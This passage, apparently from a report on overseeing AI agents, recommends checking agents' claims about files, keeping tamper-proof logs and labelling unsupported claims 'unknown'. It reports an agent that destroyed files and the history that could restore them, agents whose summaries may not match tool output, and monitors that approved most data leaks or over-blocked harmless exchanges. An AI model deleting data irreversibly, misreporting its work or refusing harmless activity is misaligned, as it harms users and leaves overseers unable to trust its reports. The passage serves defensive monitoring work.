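| Agent's claim | Independent check |
|---|---|
| "The folder exists" | List the parent directory |
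| "The files are in the new folder" | Compare their number and contents with a list made before the move |
| "The backup is complete" | Restore a file from it and compare it with the original |
| "This folder contains only test data" | Follow every link to its real location before deleting |
| "The data cannot be restored" | Try to restore them |

Xu's test with the customer's true stored value comes closest to measuring the benefit of such checks. The true value gave perfect results only when combined with a rule for comparing it. The test concerned leaked personal data, so it doesn't show how many file losses a directory listing would prevent. But it suggests that the builder should write the comparison as ordinary code wherever possible, instead of relying on a language model to notice a discrepancy in the listing.

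The software around the agent should also log every command, its full output and whether it succeeded, and store the log where the agent can't write. In the junctions case, the agent destroyed both the files and the local history that could have restored them. A log on another machine would have survived, as would a copy of the repository. Neither Xu nor Liao measured how much protected logs improve detection, and a log can't show a failure that the tool didn't register. The log mainly lets a monitor or an investigator compare the agent's summary with what the tools returned.

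Any claim that neither a state check nor a log supports should count as "unknown", and the agent shouldn't delete or overwrite anything based on it. Language models rarely choose this answer themselves. Xu gave them cases that no monitor could have judged and let them answer that they couldn't verify a case, but they did so only 12.6% of the time. Llama-3.1-8B approved 98% of the leaks, while Claude Sonnet 4 blocked 81% of the harmless exchanges. The monitor's code should therefore assign the label whenever the required evidence is missing.

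When a check contradicts the agent, the software should add the correct result to the transcript and remove the false claim or clearly mark it. For models prone to self-conditioning, correcting the record should also make further errors less likely.
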